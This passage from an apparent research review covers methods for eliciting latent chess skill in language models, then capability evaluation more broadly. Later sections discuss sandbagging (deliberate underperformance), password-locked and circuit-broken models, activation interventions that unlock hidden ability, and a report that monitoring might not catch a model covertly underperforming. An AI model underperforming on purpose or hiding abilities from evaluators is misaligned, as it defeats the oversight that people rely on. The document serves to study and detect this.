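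The written lines suggest that a good move doesn't always depend on a good analysis. On the tactical puzzles, Queen's first move was sound 91.6% of the time, but its whole predicted line was free of mistakes only 68.8% of the time. A sound first move therefore came with a faulty continuation in 22.8% of puzzles, compared with 16.8% for Sol and 15.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these mistakes may come too late in the line to affect the choice of first move. For Sol and Gemini, the line in the answer may also differ from the reasoning before it.

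An experimenter with access to the reasoning text could also edit it to test whether it affects the model's move. In the Légal example, the experimenter might replace the checkmate with a false statement that Black's king escapes to d7. If the model then no longer played Nxe5, the written line must have influenced its choice. If it still played Nxe5, it either ignored the line or spotted the error, so the experiment would need many positions and some harmless edits for comparison.

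Some systems are built so that the search has to affect the move. Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained language models to plan in board games in two ways, both of which improved play. In external planning, a separate program builds a tree of possible moves, uses the model to suggest moves and judge positions, and picks a move from the results, so changing the judgements can change the move. In internal planning, the model writes out the tree as text and then chooses a move. The model could still ignore the tree, but this is easy to check by comparing its final move with the branch it rated highest.

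## Methods for drawing out chess ability, and what each recovered

When a model does better at chess after someone changes its prompt, checks its answers or trains it further, the skill may have been latent, or the change may have supplied it. A prompt of a few pages can't supply much, but feedback from a chess engine can supply a great deal, and enough training on an engine's moves can teach a model the whole game. Methods that supply more information often raise scores further, but they make it harder to tell how much of the skill was latent.

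### Searching for a better prompt

Hand-made prompts brought GPT-4o close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but finding them took a lot of trial and error. Automatic prompt optimization uses software to do this search. Lesort and colleagues compared six such programs on eight models. Every search began with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The programs tested changes on a training set of 559 puzzles, and the researchers scored the resulting prompts on another 559.

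- BFS and BRS only add solved examples, which they collect from the model's own correct answers. BRS also tries out many combinations of them.
- COPRO only rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best.
- MIPROv2 searches through combinations of instructions and examples.
- GEPA keeps several prompts, each the best on some of the puzzles, and has another language model revise them in the light of their errors.
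- SIMBA compares successful and failed attempts, then adds either a rule that it draws from the difference or a successful attempt as an example.

The table shows the percentage of test puzzles each model solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimizer | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 (SIMBA) | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 (GEPA) | Yes |
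| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 (GEPA) | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 (GEPA) | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 (GEPA) | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 (SIMBA) | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | No improvement | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 (SIMBA) | No |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained about 42 puzzles, moving from behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark to ahead of both. The other three significant gains are less certain because they are only 10 or 11 puzzles each, and the significance tests account for variation between runs but not for the choice of puzzles. For example, if a model solves 25 puzzles with a new prompt that it missed with the old one, but misses 15 that it had solved, the net gain of 10 has a 95% margin of error of about 12 and could disappear on a new set of puzzles. Flash Lite's gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

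Flash Lite's ability to solve those puzzles must have been latent, because its best prompts were far too short to teach chess. They averaged 930 characters, about 78% of them in solved examples and the rest in chess advice. Better formatting can explain only part of the gain. With the starting prompt, 4.9% of the model's answers were illegal or unreadable. If it had done as well on those as on the rest, its 26.3% score on two-move puzzles would have risen by about a tenth (1/0.951² is 1.11), or less than 3 points.

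Much of what the search found was specific to the model it was run on. Flash Lite's best prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. But the best prompt for Jev, a system that picks from the legal moves instead of generating text, raised the scores of all seven, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. DeepSeek scored 17.6% with Jev's prompt and 16.3% with the best prompt from its own searches. Because those searches missed a better prompt, a search's best score is only a lower limit on what prompting could draw out.

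Optimization can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 31.7% to 23.2% with examples from BFS. Luna normally writes about 1,500 tokens per answer, and the short worked examples may have led it to reason less.

The improvement on puzzles barely carried over to games. In short games against Stockfish, Flash Lite's mean regret fell from 56 to 53 centipawns, a difference well within chance, and its median stayed at 8. Advice to look at forcing moves first should help more in puzzles than in ordinary positions, because every puzzle has a winning continuation. With only 30 games per prompt, the test could also have missed a modest improvement.

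### Several tries, with an engine to check them

A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on a later one, but this requires a way to choose among its answers. A vote relies only on the model's own output. Tang instead used Stockfish to choose, on the 300 checkmate puzzles he used to test KinGPT, which contain 600 positions where the model has to find a move.

In the simpler test, a model got up to ten independent tries at a position, which counted as solved if any of them was right. In the other test, a program checked each move before the next try. It first rejected illegal moves, then used Stockfish to reject legal moves that did not bring checkmate closer. After each rejection, the program returned a description of the error and a list of legal moves to try instead. The table gives the percentage of positions solved. ChessGPT is RedPajama fine-tuned on chess text, and it has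 a base and a chat version.

| Model | One try | Ten tries | Ten tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.7 | 3.8 | 12.1 |
| RedPajama 3B | 1.2 | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| ChessGPT, base | 27.9 | 58.7 | 33.8 |
| ChessGPT, chat | 21.3 | 38.0 | 29.6 |

Much of the knowledge behind RedPajama's rise from 1.2% to 21.2% comes from the engine, so the rise may overstate the model's hidden ability. Stockfish determines when the search is over, so after a wrong move the model loses one try rather than the whole position. The feedback also gives the model a list of moves that includes the right one. A program that picked ten different moves at random from a list of 30 would find the one right move a third of the time. With 50 moves, as in one of Tang's examples, it would succeed a fifth of the time, which is about RedPajama's rate.

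Tang argues that the loop gives general models gains comparable to those from ChessGPT's fine-tuning, at a fraction of the cost. That may be a good reason to build such a system, although Stockfish alone found the right move in every position. The gains don't show that RedPajama knew the moves. ChessGPT's 27.9% was also harder to reach, because it had only one answer per position and no help from an engine.

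The ten tries without feedback are more informative about the models. RedPajama rarely had the right move among its ten, partly because in half the positions it produced no legal move. ChessGPT's base version included the right move in 58.7% of positions, about twice what ten independent random picks from 30 legal moves would achieve. It therefore gave many right moves a fair probability even when it did not choose them first. It cannot play at that level, however, because without an engine nobody would know which of the ten moves to use.

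ChessGPT did worse with feedback than with simple repetition, perhaps because the complaints and lists of moves in the feedback look nothing like the chess text it trained on.

A checker that only tests whether moves are legal avoids most of these problems. If the harness rejects illegal moves and grades the first legal one, as Dynomight's did for the OpenAI models, the score doesn't depend on an engine's judgement of which moves are good. It measures how well the model chooses moves when an illegal attempt doesn't forfeit the game.

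### Fine-tuning in two formats

Fine-tuning ought to make the choice of prompt less important. If a model can already play chess, a little training in any sensible format should connect that format to the skill. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) tested this on the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. The post was originally titled "Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation", but a commenter thought this claimed too much and suggested the current, narrower title.

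The researchers took test positions from about 6,000 slow games between people on Lichess, 500 games between different levels of Stockfish, and 300 games played by GPT-3.5 models. They stopped each game at a random point from the third move onwards and asked the model for the next move at temperature 1.

Their main measure was the illegal-move rate. They also measured regret, but only in positions where every version they compared made a legal move. This keeps the comparison fair but excludes the positions where the models were most likely to go wrong, so it understates the differences in regret.

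In one group of prompts, the user's message gave the whole game as a single list of moves. The instructions described the model as a chess tutor who suggests moves at a 2000 Elo level. In the other group, the moves alternated between user and assistant messages.

Among the prompts that almost always produced something in the form of a chess move, illegal-move rates ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. Leaving out the Elo level made hardly any difference. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message helped a lot. Adding examples of the expected output made the model much worse, possibly in part because one of the three examples, "aRxd3#", was invalid notation (the correct form is Raxd3#).

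The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately on each prompt with best-of-N training, in which the model proposes N moves for a position and trains on the best one. Because the model proposes all the moves itself, the training mainly increases how often it plays good moves it can already find, though picking the best one adds some outside knowledge.

Training removed most of the differences that came from wording. The five versions trained on a single list of moves had similar illegal-move rates and often chose the same move. The versions trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves and had somewhat worse regret. They agreed with the trained single-list versions less often than the untrained model did when given a single-list prompt. So the same model, after the same kind of fine-tuning, reached different levels depending on the format.

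No version made as few illegal moves as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which, without any fine-tuning, made them about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. The researchers concluded that either the chat format or the earlier chat training was limiting gpt-3.5-turbo under all their prompts.

It is unclear whether more training would close the gap between formats. Commenters asked how large N was, how many examples the training used, and whether the researchers had repeated each run. One suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small set of added weights, which could make it too weak to close the gap.

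Best-of-N training may also have made the comparison between formats unfair. If each version trained on moves it had proposed in its own format, the versions with separate messages had worse proposals to choose from and so learned from worse moves. A fairer test would train both formats on the same engine moves, with increasing amounts of data and several runs of each.

The closest later test on a stronger model is Dynomight's work with GPT-4o, which included some fine-tuning. Willison found the fine-tuning results less convincing than the prompting results. Nobody seems to have settled whether the gap between the two formats would remain in a stronger model, but the GPT-3.5 result shows that a score after fine-tuning is not an upper limit on what a model can do.

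### Learning from a weaker player

Best-of-N training needs someone or something that can recognize good moves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher, as part of the larger question of how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They used base models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family, and chess puzzles were one of their three test tasks.

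The researchers fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on 50,000 puzzles with the correct answers. The teacher then answered another 50,000 puzzles, and a larger model, the student, trained on those answers, mistakes included. The researchers also trained the larger model on correct answers to set a ceiling for the student's performance. The puzzles were written as PGN move lists, the format in which these models had already seen games, and only the first move of the solution counted.

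The main measure is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If a teacher solves 20% of puzzles, the ceiling is 70% and the student solves 40%, the student has recovered 20 of 50 points, so PGR is 0.4. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Students recovered over 40% of the gap in some cases when the teacher was only a little smaller than they were, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, whereas on the language tasks they recovered a larger share.

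Bootstrapping, in which the small model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught the next, worked better than having the small model teach a much larger one directly. Each step used a new set of 50,000 puzzles. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off.

Some large students that learned from much smaller teachers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. Training on a weak model's answers apparently made them less likely to play moves they could already find.

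The ceiling is also an imperfect measure of latent ability, because training on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers can teach a model something new about tactics. The ceiling therefore reflects both old and new skill, although Burns and colleagues describe it as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows".

*Trust Functions* (2026) again used weak teachers and chess puzzles, but with smaller students from the Qwen3 family, and trained them to rely on a teacher's answers selectively. The researchers tested each model with three sampling settings and reported its best result, to avoid underrating a model because of its settings.

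### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* to three small base models: Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each prompt gave the position in FEN, listed the legal moves and asked the model to reason before it answered.

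For each of about 19,200 puzzle positions, the model wrote eight answers. The training method, GRPO, compares these answers with one another. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers earn the same reward, none has an advantage over the rest, so the model learns nothing about chess from that position.

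This is a serious problem for a weak player if only the correct move earns a reward, since all eight answers will often be wrong. Hwang and colleagues therefore tried a second reward based on the winning chances after the move, as estimated by Ruoss and colleagues' large transformer. A decent move then earns more than a terrible one, even if neither solves the puzzle.

With the all-or-nothing reward, the smaller Qwen and Llama learned nothing useful. With the graded reward, all three models did better than copies trained directly on the correct moves, but they levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles. Hwang and colleagues contrast this with a score of 66.5% for a model rated 1800. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct got that score on the same puzzles when given the full move lists, so the comparison is with another language model.

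Better examples of reasoning did not help. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the larger Qwen and Llama on about 1,000 summaries of o3's chess analysis. Both models then wrote more thorough analyses, but Qwen reached a similar plateau and Llama did worse than before.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess and that reinforcement learning could not supply it. They gave each model a position in FEN notation and one to five moves, and asked for the resulting FEN. All the models scored 0%. But an exact FEN is hard to write, so a model could keep track of the board and still fail through clerical errors. In a second test, which asked for the better of two moves, the instruction-tuned versions were right 52% to 54% of the time. This is barely better than chance, and is stronger evidence that they lacked chess knowledge.

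Even the 25% to 30% may overstate how much chess the models learned. The prompt listed legal moves in SAN, which marks checkmates with #, so a model can solve a puzzle whose answer is checkmate by learning to prefer moves that end in #. In one published example, the trained 3-billion-weight Qwen chose Qg7# from the list, but its written reasoning placed Black's king in the center when it was in the corner.

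This could also explain why the models did much worse when Hwang and colleagues switched the moves to UCI, which has no marks for check or checkmate. They suggest the reason is that UCI is rarer in pretraining text, which may also be true. Repeating the training with the marks removed from the SAN list would separate the two explanations.

Other researchers supplied the missing knowledge before they began reinforcement learning. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved almost no puzzles, so it would have earned almost no rewards. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 40,000 puzzles with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on a separate set to produce C1-4B, the model that Tang compared with KinGPT. *ChessArena* (2025) used a similar sequence for an 8-billion-parameter model, starting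 with text about rules and tactics. Most of the skill in these systems must be new, since the original models could hardly play.

### Revealed or taught

The amount of training data needed for a gain is a rough guide to whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the new data. Flash Lite needed a few solved examples, and GPT-3.5 in chat mode needed 100, by Dynomight's reading of a social media post. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) made ChessLLM by training OpenLLaMA on complete games, which came to 20 billion tokens by Hwang and colleagues' count. They reported a rating of 1788, which Tang recalculates as 1530. In Tang's puzzle test, the original OpenLLaMA gave a legal move on the first try in only 5.5% of positions, so ChessLLM learned most of its chess from the new data.

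The 50,000 puzzles that Burns and colleagues used fall in between. The KinGPT version trained on about 55,000 positions still made mostly illegal moves, which suggests that the GPT-4 models owed most of their skill to pretraining. The comparison is loose, though, because KinGPT's positions came from engine games instead of puzzles, and a large pretrained model can learn more from each example.

A sudden improvement during fine-tuning also suggests that the model already had the skill. In *UniMaia* (2026), ChessGPT had already trained on a large amount of chess text, and it stopped improving after about 50 steps of fine-tuning to predict the next move. Further training made its predictions more confident but no more accurate. However, a model that is only learning to format its answers will also improve suddenly, so the illegal-move rate and the quality of legal moves should be plotted separately.

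Comparing a model's scores across formats takes less work and can suggest whether it has hidden ability. The gap was large for GPT-3.5, but Hwang and colleagues found that FEN and PGN worked about equally well for their models. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) likewise found similar scores for three ways of writing the board, using a Qwen2.5 model with no chess-specific training. A large gap is a sign of hidden ability, because a model that can't play will do badly in every format. A small gap is little evidence either way, since a strong model may handle all the formats well.

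To see what reinforcement learning changed, it helps to compare one answer from the trained model with several from the model before this training. If the trained model's first choice is usually a move that the earlier model would have found within a few tries, training has mainly made the model more consistent. The figures in *VAM* (2026) allow a rough estimate for Qwen2.5. Its totals imply eight sampled answers for each of 100,000 positions. The 3-billion-weight model got 5.7% of its answers right, and the 7-billion-weight model got 8.9% right.

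If every position were equally hard, at least one of eight answers would be right in 38% of positions for the smaller model and 53% for the larger one. The true shares must be lower, because the right answers cluster in the easy positions. Eight random picks from 30 legal moves would include the right one about 24% of the time. A score of 25% to 30% after training therefore does not show that a model can find moves it never produced before training. The comparison is imperfect, because the estimate comes from different positions and Hwang and colleagues required complete solutions.

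Testing on new positions rules out memorized answers, but training may still have taught the skill, since networks trained from scratch also generalize. A stricter test is to train on one kind of position, such as endgames, and check for improvement on a very different kind, such as openings. An even stricter test is to train on answers too weak to explain the result. If the student clearly outplays its teacher, it seems to have had the extra skill already. This test also needs a control, however, because *Transcendence* showed that a network with no earlier knowledge of chess can outplay the people it learned from if their mistakes are scattered.

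The best control is a second model pretrained in the same way but on text that contains no chess. Researchers would give both models the same fine-tuning and the same test. The second model's score would show how much chess the fine-tuning can teach by itself, and the difference between the two scores would depend on the chess in the original's pretraining. Part of that difference may arise because the original learns chess faster during fine-tuning, not because it already had the skill. The comparison is therefore clearest when the fine-tuning is short and gives the second model little chance to learn.

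*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) follows small chess models through three stages: pretraining on human games, fine-tuning on computer-generated reasoning, and reinforcement learning on puzzles. The models use only 81 tokens, with four for each move. Researchers who control all three stages can shorten or remove pretraining and measure how much the other two still achieve. Repeating pretraining would cost far too much for a large commercial model but is affordable for small ones.

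## What a poor score can tell an evaluator

An evaluator usually receives a model after training and can't afford to pretrain a second copy without the relevant text. Often the evaluator has only a low score to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to elicit it, as tests of GPT-4o did until Dynomight changed the prompt. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers often call sandbagging, either because it aimed for a low score or because someone trained it to score low.

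These explanations differ in what they predict when the evaluator changes the test:

| Change | Ability absent | Test failed to draw it out | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New formats | Low scores in every format | Often large differences between formats | Low scores wherever the cause of the underperformance is present |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Tidier answers, but few more correct ones | Often a clear gain | Possibly no gain |
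| Brief fine-tuning on correct answers | Slow gains that depend on the amount of data | Quick gains from little data | Quick gains, if the model also underperforms on the training tasks |
| Changes to activations | Little gain | A gain, if the change restores a blocked or overridden answer | A gain, if the change matches the cause |

Even a large, quick gain doesn't show whether the model had been underperforming deliberately. If there is no gain, any of the three explanations could still be true, because the evaluator may have chosen the wrong format, examples or activations to change.

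*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when tested. It possesses the ability if it would do the task well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary.

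One good result under a reasonable prompt shows that a model has an ability, but even many bad results leave open the possibility that an untried prompt would work. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, unless the model reached it by reciting memorized answers or using a shortcut, such as picking the moves marked as checkmate from a list.

### How much a failure should count

Failures still provide some evidence. Suppose an evaluator considers it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it, and expects any one format to reveal the ability 30% of the time if it is present. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability after n independent failures is

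P = p(1 − r)ⁿ / (p(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − p)

where p is the initial probability (0.5) and r is the chance that a format reveals the ability (0.3). After one failure, this gives 0.35/0.85, or 41%. After five failures it gives 14%, since 0.7 to the power of 5 is about 0.17.

The formula assumes that each format succeeds or fails independently, which is rarely true. Five differently worded chess prompts sent through the same chat service all have markers between the game and the reply. If those markers hide the skill, all five prompts will fail.

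Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the formats share a fault that hides the ability completely, and that otherwise each format reveals it 60% of the time. Any single format still has a 30% chance of success, as before, but repeated failures are now much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

| Failures | Belief that the ability is present, independent formats | Belief, formats that may share a fault |
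|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 37% |
| 5 | 14% | 34% |
| 9 | 4% | 33% |

Because the tests may share a fault, no number of further failures can lower the belief below one in three. An evaluator therefore learns more from a different kind of test than from another rewording. In chess, the evaluator might switch from a chat model to a completion model, add a list of the pieces, or fine-tune the model briefly.

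Poor scores are even weaker evidence of inability if the model may be underperforming deliberately. If a capable model doing this has only a 1% chance of revealing its ability in each format, five independent failures reduce the evaluator's belief that the model has the ability from 50% to 49%.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by deliberately hiding a model's abilities. They fine-tuned a fairly strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover, and the researchers can then try to recover it without the password.

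The experiments used five tasks: writing code, solving math problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions, explaining mistakes in code, and a toy task of applying a series of simple functions to numbers. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. The locked model had also learned to answer these questions badly when the prompt included a correctly worked example, so prompting with examples alone would not have reliably unlocked it.

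The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models surpassed Llama but often remained well below their performance with the password, no matter how many answers they were trained on. Burns and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they trained stronger models on weaker models' answers to chess puzzles. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

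They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for correct answers without showing them any. This recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code. It worked much worse in math when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward. Hwang and colleagues had the same problem when they rewarded their small chess models only for the correct move. Failure to learn from rewards is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent. The chess models' near-random choices between two moves are better evidence of absence, though they too come from a single kind of test.

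An artificial lock may be easier to open than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In the toy task, models that learned the lock during their original training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it afterwards, although the total was still small.

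### Unlocking a model through its activations

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, which are harder to elicit ability from because additional training disrupts their activations whenever the locked ability would come into play. The tasks were writing code and answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden ability, but only fine-tuning worked for code, and steering the activations failed.

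Le and colleagues tested that last result again with a different way of changing activations. They took the average activations when a model answers honestly, subtracted the average when it underperforms, and scaled the difference to a direction v of length 1. They then changed the activations h to

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t*v

Here h · v is the model's current position along the direction, and t* is its position when it answers honestly. The formula replaces the current position with the honest one. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount, so the final position depends on the starting one.

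The difference matters because the lock releases abruptly. In one model with 1.5 billion weights, the locked position was about −28 and the honest one about +68. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the model about 61% of the way between them, to roughly +31. Setting the position to zero, 29% of the way, recovered only 26% of the hidden performance. An evaluator who stopped there might have concluded that the model had little hidden ability.

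The new method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores on two password-locked versions of Mistral 7B that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and 44% on their locked Gemma 2 9B. It recovered at least 94% on eleven locked models that Le and colleagues built. A random direction recovered almost nothing.

These figures overstate what an evaluator could do without inside knowledge, because the researchers used the password to record the honest activations. A few honest answers might be enough, and they need not be about the hidden subject, since a direction taken from grade-school science questions also unlocked answers to hazardous ones. But models that underperformed for different reasons, such as an instruction in the prompt or a trained lock, had nearly unrelated directions. An evaluator who doesn't know the cause therefore can't rely on a direction taken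 from another model.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, changed the activations differently, by switching off attention heads. They compared how four models behaved when told to answer correctly and when given incentives to answer wrongly, and looked for heads whose outputs had stopped varying with those of their usual group. Switching off a small share of these heads recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random ones did on average, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were told to answer correctly. This method also needs recordings of the model answering honestly.

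Le and colleagues could not get coherent answers from circuit-broken models with any fixed change to the activations, because later layers disrupted the repaired activations again. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also reports that ordinary steering mostly fails on such models. A model may therefore still have an ability even if changing its activations does not bring it out.

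### Raising a score without finding the cause

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could recognize deliberate underperformance without knowing which models to suspect. One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability unless they received a trigger. The other team had to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly when it couldn't train them, and two when it could.

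Raising the low scores was much easier than explaining them. Fine-tuning on one correct answer to a test question fully restored both underperforming models' performance, although the team ran out of time to try this on every task during the game and collected some of the evidence afterward. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. An evaluator who sees a gain can therefore correct the estimate of what the model can do and still not know why its first score was low.

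Training the models on tasks where they had not been underperforming did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found such training ineffective, although training on demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked another. If a model underperforms only on the most sensitive questions, fine-tuning it on harmless substitutes may not fix the problem.

### When a low score supports an upper bound

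A low score can support the claim that a model can't do something, but only with further assumptions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the argument for fine-tuning into steps. The developer lists plausible reasons for underperformance, such as an aversion to harmful tasks, imitation of less capable humans, or a deliberate attempt to look safe. The developer must then show that the model would underperform on the training tasks for the same reasons, that training penalizes this underperformance, and that the penalty removes it.

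Each step can fail. Suppose the developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training never corrects it. Training can also fail to penalize underperformance when people can neither perform a task as well as the model nor judge its answers, because a mediocre answer may then earn as much reward as an excellent one. Human demonstrations may even teach the wrong strategy for a model. Redwood Research cites a test of AI research skills in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did.

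The bound also depends on whose efforts it is supposed to cover. A hundred full-time testers can plausibly stand in for a lone attacker with the same access to a model, but not for everyone who might fine-tune its published weights. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve. Once the weights are published, the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test finds more capability.

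A safety margin allows for imperfect elicitation. If experience suggests that better methods might add ten points to a score, a developer could act when the score comes within ten points of the level considered dangerous. The chess results show that this margin is hard to choose, because gains vary and a margin based on typical gains would not cover an unusually large one. Prompt search added 7.6 points to one model's puzzle score and nothing to another's, and fine-tuning the same model in two formats produced two different levels of performance.

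### What laboratories and evaluators do

Differences in elicitation can matter more than differences between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found this in 2024 for some agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likens the gains from elicitation to those from 5 to 20 times as much training compute. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes its researchers' checklist, which includes a baseline, a pilot study, safeguards against leaked answers, and fixes for obvious failures. The researchers try prompts, tools, several attempts at each task, and groups of models that criticize one another. They also record the experiments that don't work, which helps show how much effort lies behind a low score.

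Trying many methods can instead make the score too high. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 30%, and the evaluator tests each on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so if the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 37%. Retesting the winning prompt on new questions removes this bias. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) tries to correct for both the low estimates from single runs and the inflated ones from picking the best of several noisy results. Its estimates still assume that a perfect judge selects the best answer, and a user may not have such a judge.

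*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends using a few long, realistic tasks to find the best a model can do. People can then step in when something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, stops the model. Epoch AI's revised chess harness similarly asks a model to continue if its reply is cut short.

Laboratories also test versions of their models that have had less training to refuse requests. Anthropic reports that the released version of Claude Opus 5 refused to run an influence operation, while a "helpful-only" version attempted it and fell well short of what an autonomous operation would require. The helpful-only result is much better evidence of what the released model can do than the refusal, which shows how that model behaves.

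OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both kinds of evidence. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Counting every refusal or partial answer as correct raises the score to 90%. These percentages imply that Astra refused or only partly answered 16 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. If it had done equally well on those 16, it would have exceeded the warning level without this adjustment.

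OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but the adjustment covers only refusals. Wrong answers caused by a confusing prompt still count as wrong. The same document says that evaluations in general are a lower bound, because other prompts, longer runs or fine-tuning could reveal more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes testing at maximum reasoning effort as a way to get an upper bound. Higher effort raised o4-mini's chess scores a great deal, but changing the board format raised them too, so the highest effort setting is not the limit of what a model can do.

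Another result for Astra looks like a failure of elicitation. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, each task had five candidates and exactly one was right, but the prompt did not specify how many were right. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. If the test gave credit for naming the right candidate, picking one at random would score about 20%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models gave the wrong kind of answer, perhaps naming several candidates or none, so they are poor evidence that Astra has less knowledge of proteins than Sol.

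OpenAI also told Astra to underperform on purpose, and its accuracy on one multiple-choice test fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably not catch the model reliably if it tried to do this covertly. The experiment doesn't show that the model underperforms without being told to. Still, an honest-looking transcript isn't enough to establish that a low score from such a model reflects its ability.

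Outsiders can judge a low score only if they know how hard the tester tried to elicit the capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, along with the prompts, tools and fine-tuning they used, and that they should do this elicitation before release when they will have no control over the model afterwards.

### Why chess is an easy case

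Few dangerous fields have a tool like a chess engine that can grade answers cheaply. Software security comes closest. In ExploitBench, one of the tests in OpenAI's system card, a program checks for 16 signs of progress towards breaking into a piece of software and combines the successes from five attempts. This is fair because an attacker can also see which attempt worked. In biology, checking an answer may take an expert or a laboratory experiment, which makes a wide search over prompts much more expensive.

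The large supply of chess records made it plausible that a language model had learned the game, and it gave testers a reason to try PGN as a format. A dangerous skill may appear in few texts, and developers may have removed some of those from the training data. It is then more plausible that the model lacks the skill, but if the model does have it, the evaluator has no equivalent of PGN to start from.

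Finally, testers in these cases know roughly how good performance can get. Chess engines play far better than any language model, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct showed how well a model closely related to GPT-4 could play when GPT-4 was losing. With a locked model, testers can use the password to see its full performance. For many dangerous abilities, nobody knows what full performance would look like. OpenAI writes that warning levels for several of its new biology tests are difficult to set, and it bases them partly on a survey of 14 experts. If the danger level is uncertain, any safety margin set below it is uncertain too.

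Fine-tuning a model to test for dangerous capabilities also creates a security risk that doesn't arise in chess. If training accidentally teaches a model some chess tactics, the researcher only overestimates how well it played before. But training that teaches a model to do something dangerous produces a more dangerous model, which the developer then has to keep secure.

### A quirk of one company's models?

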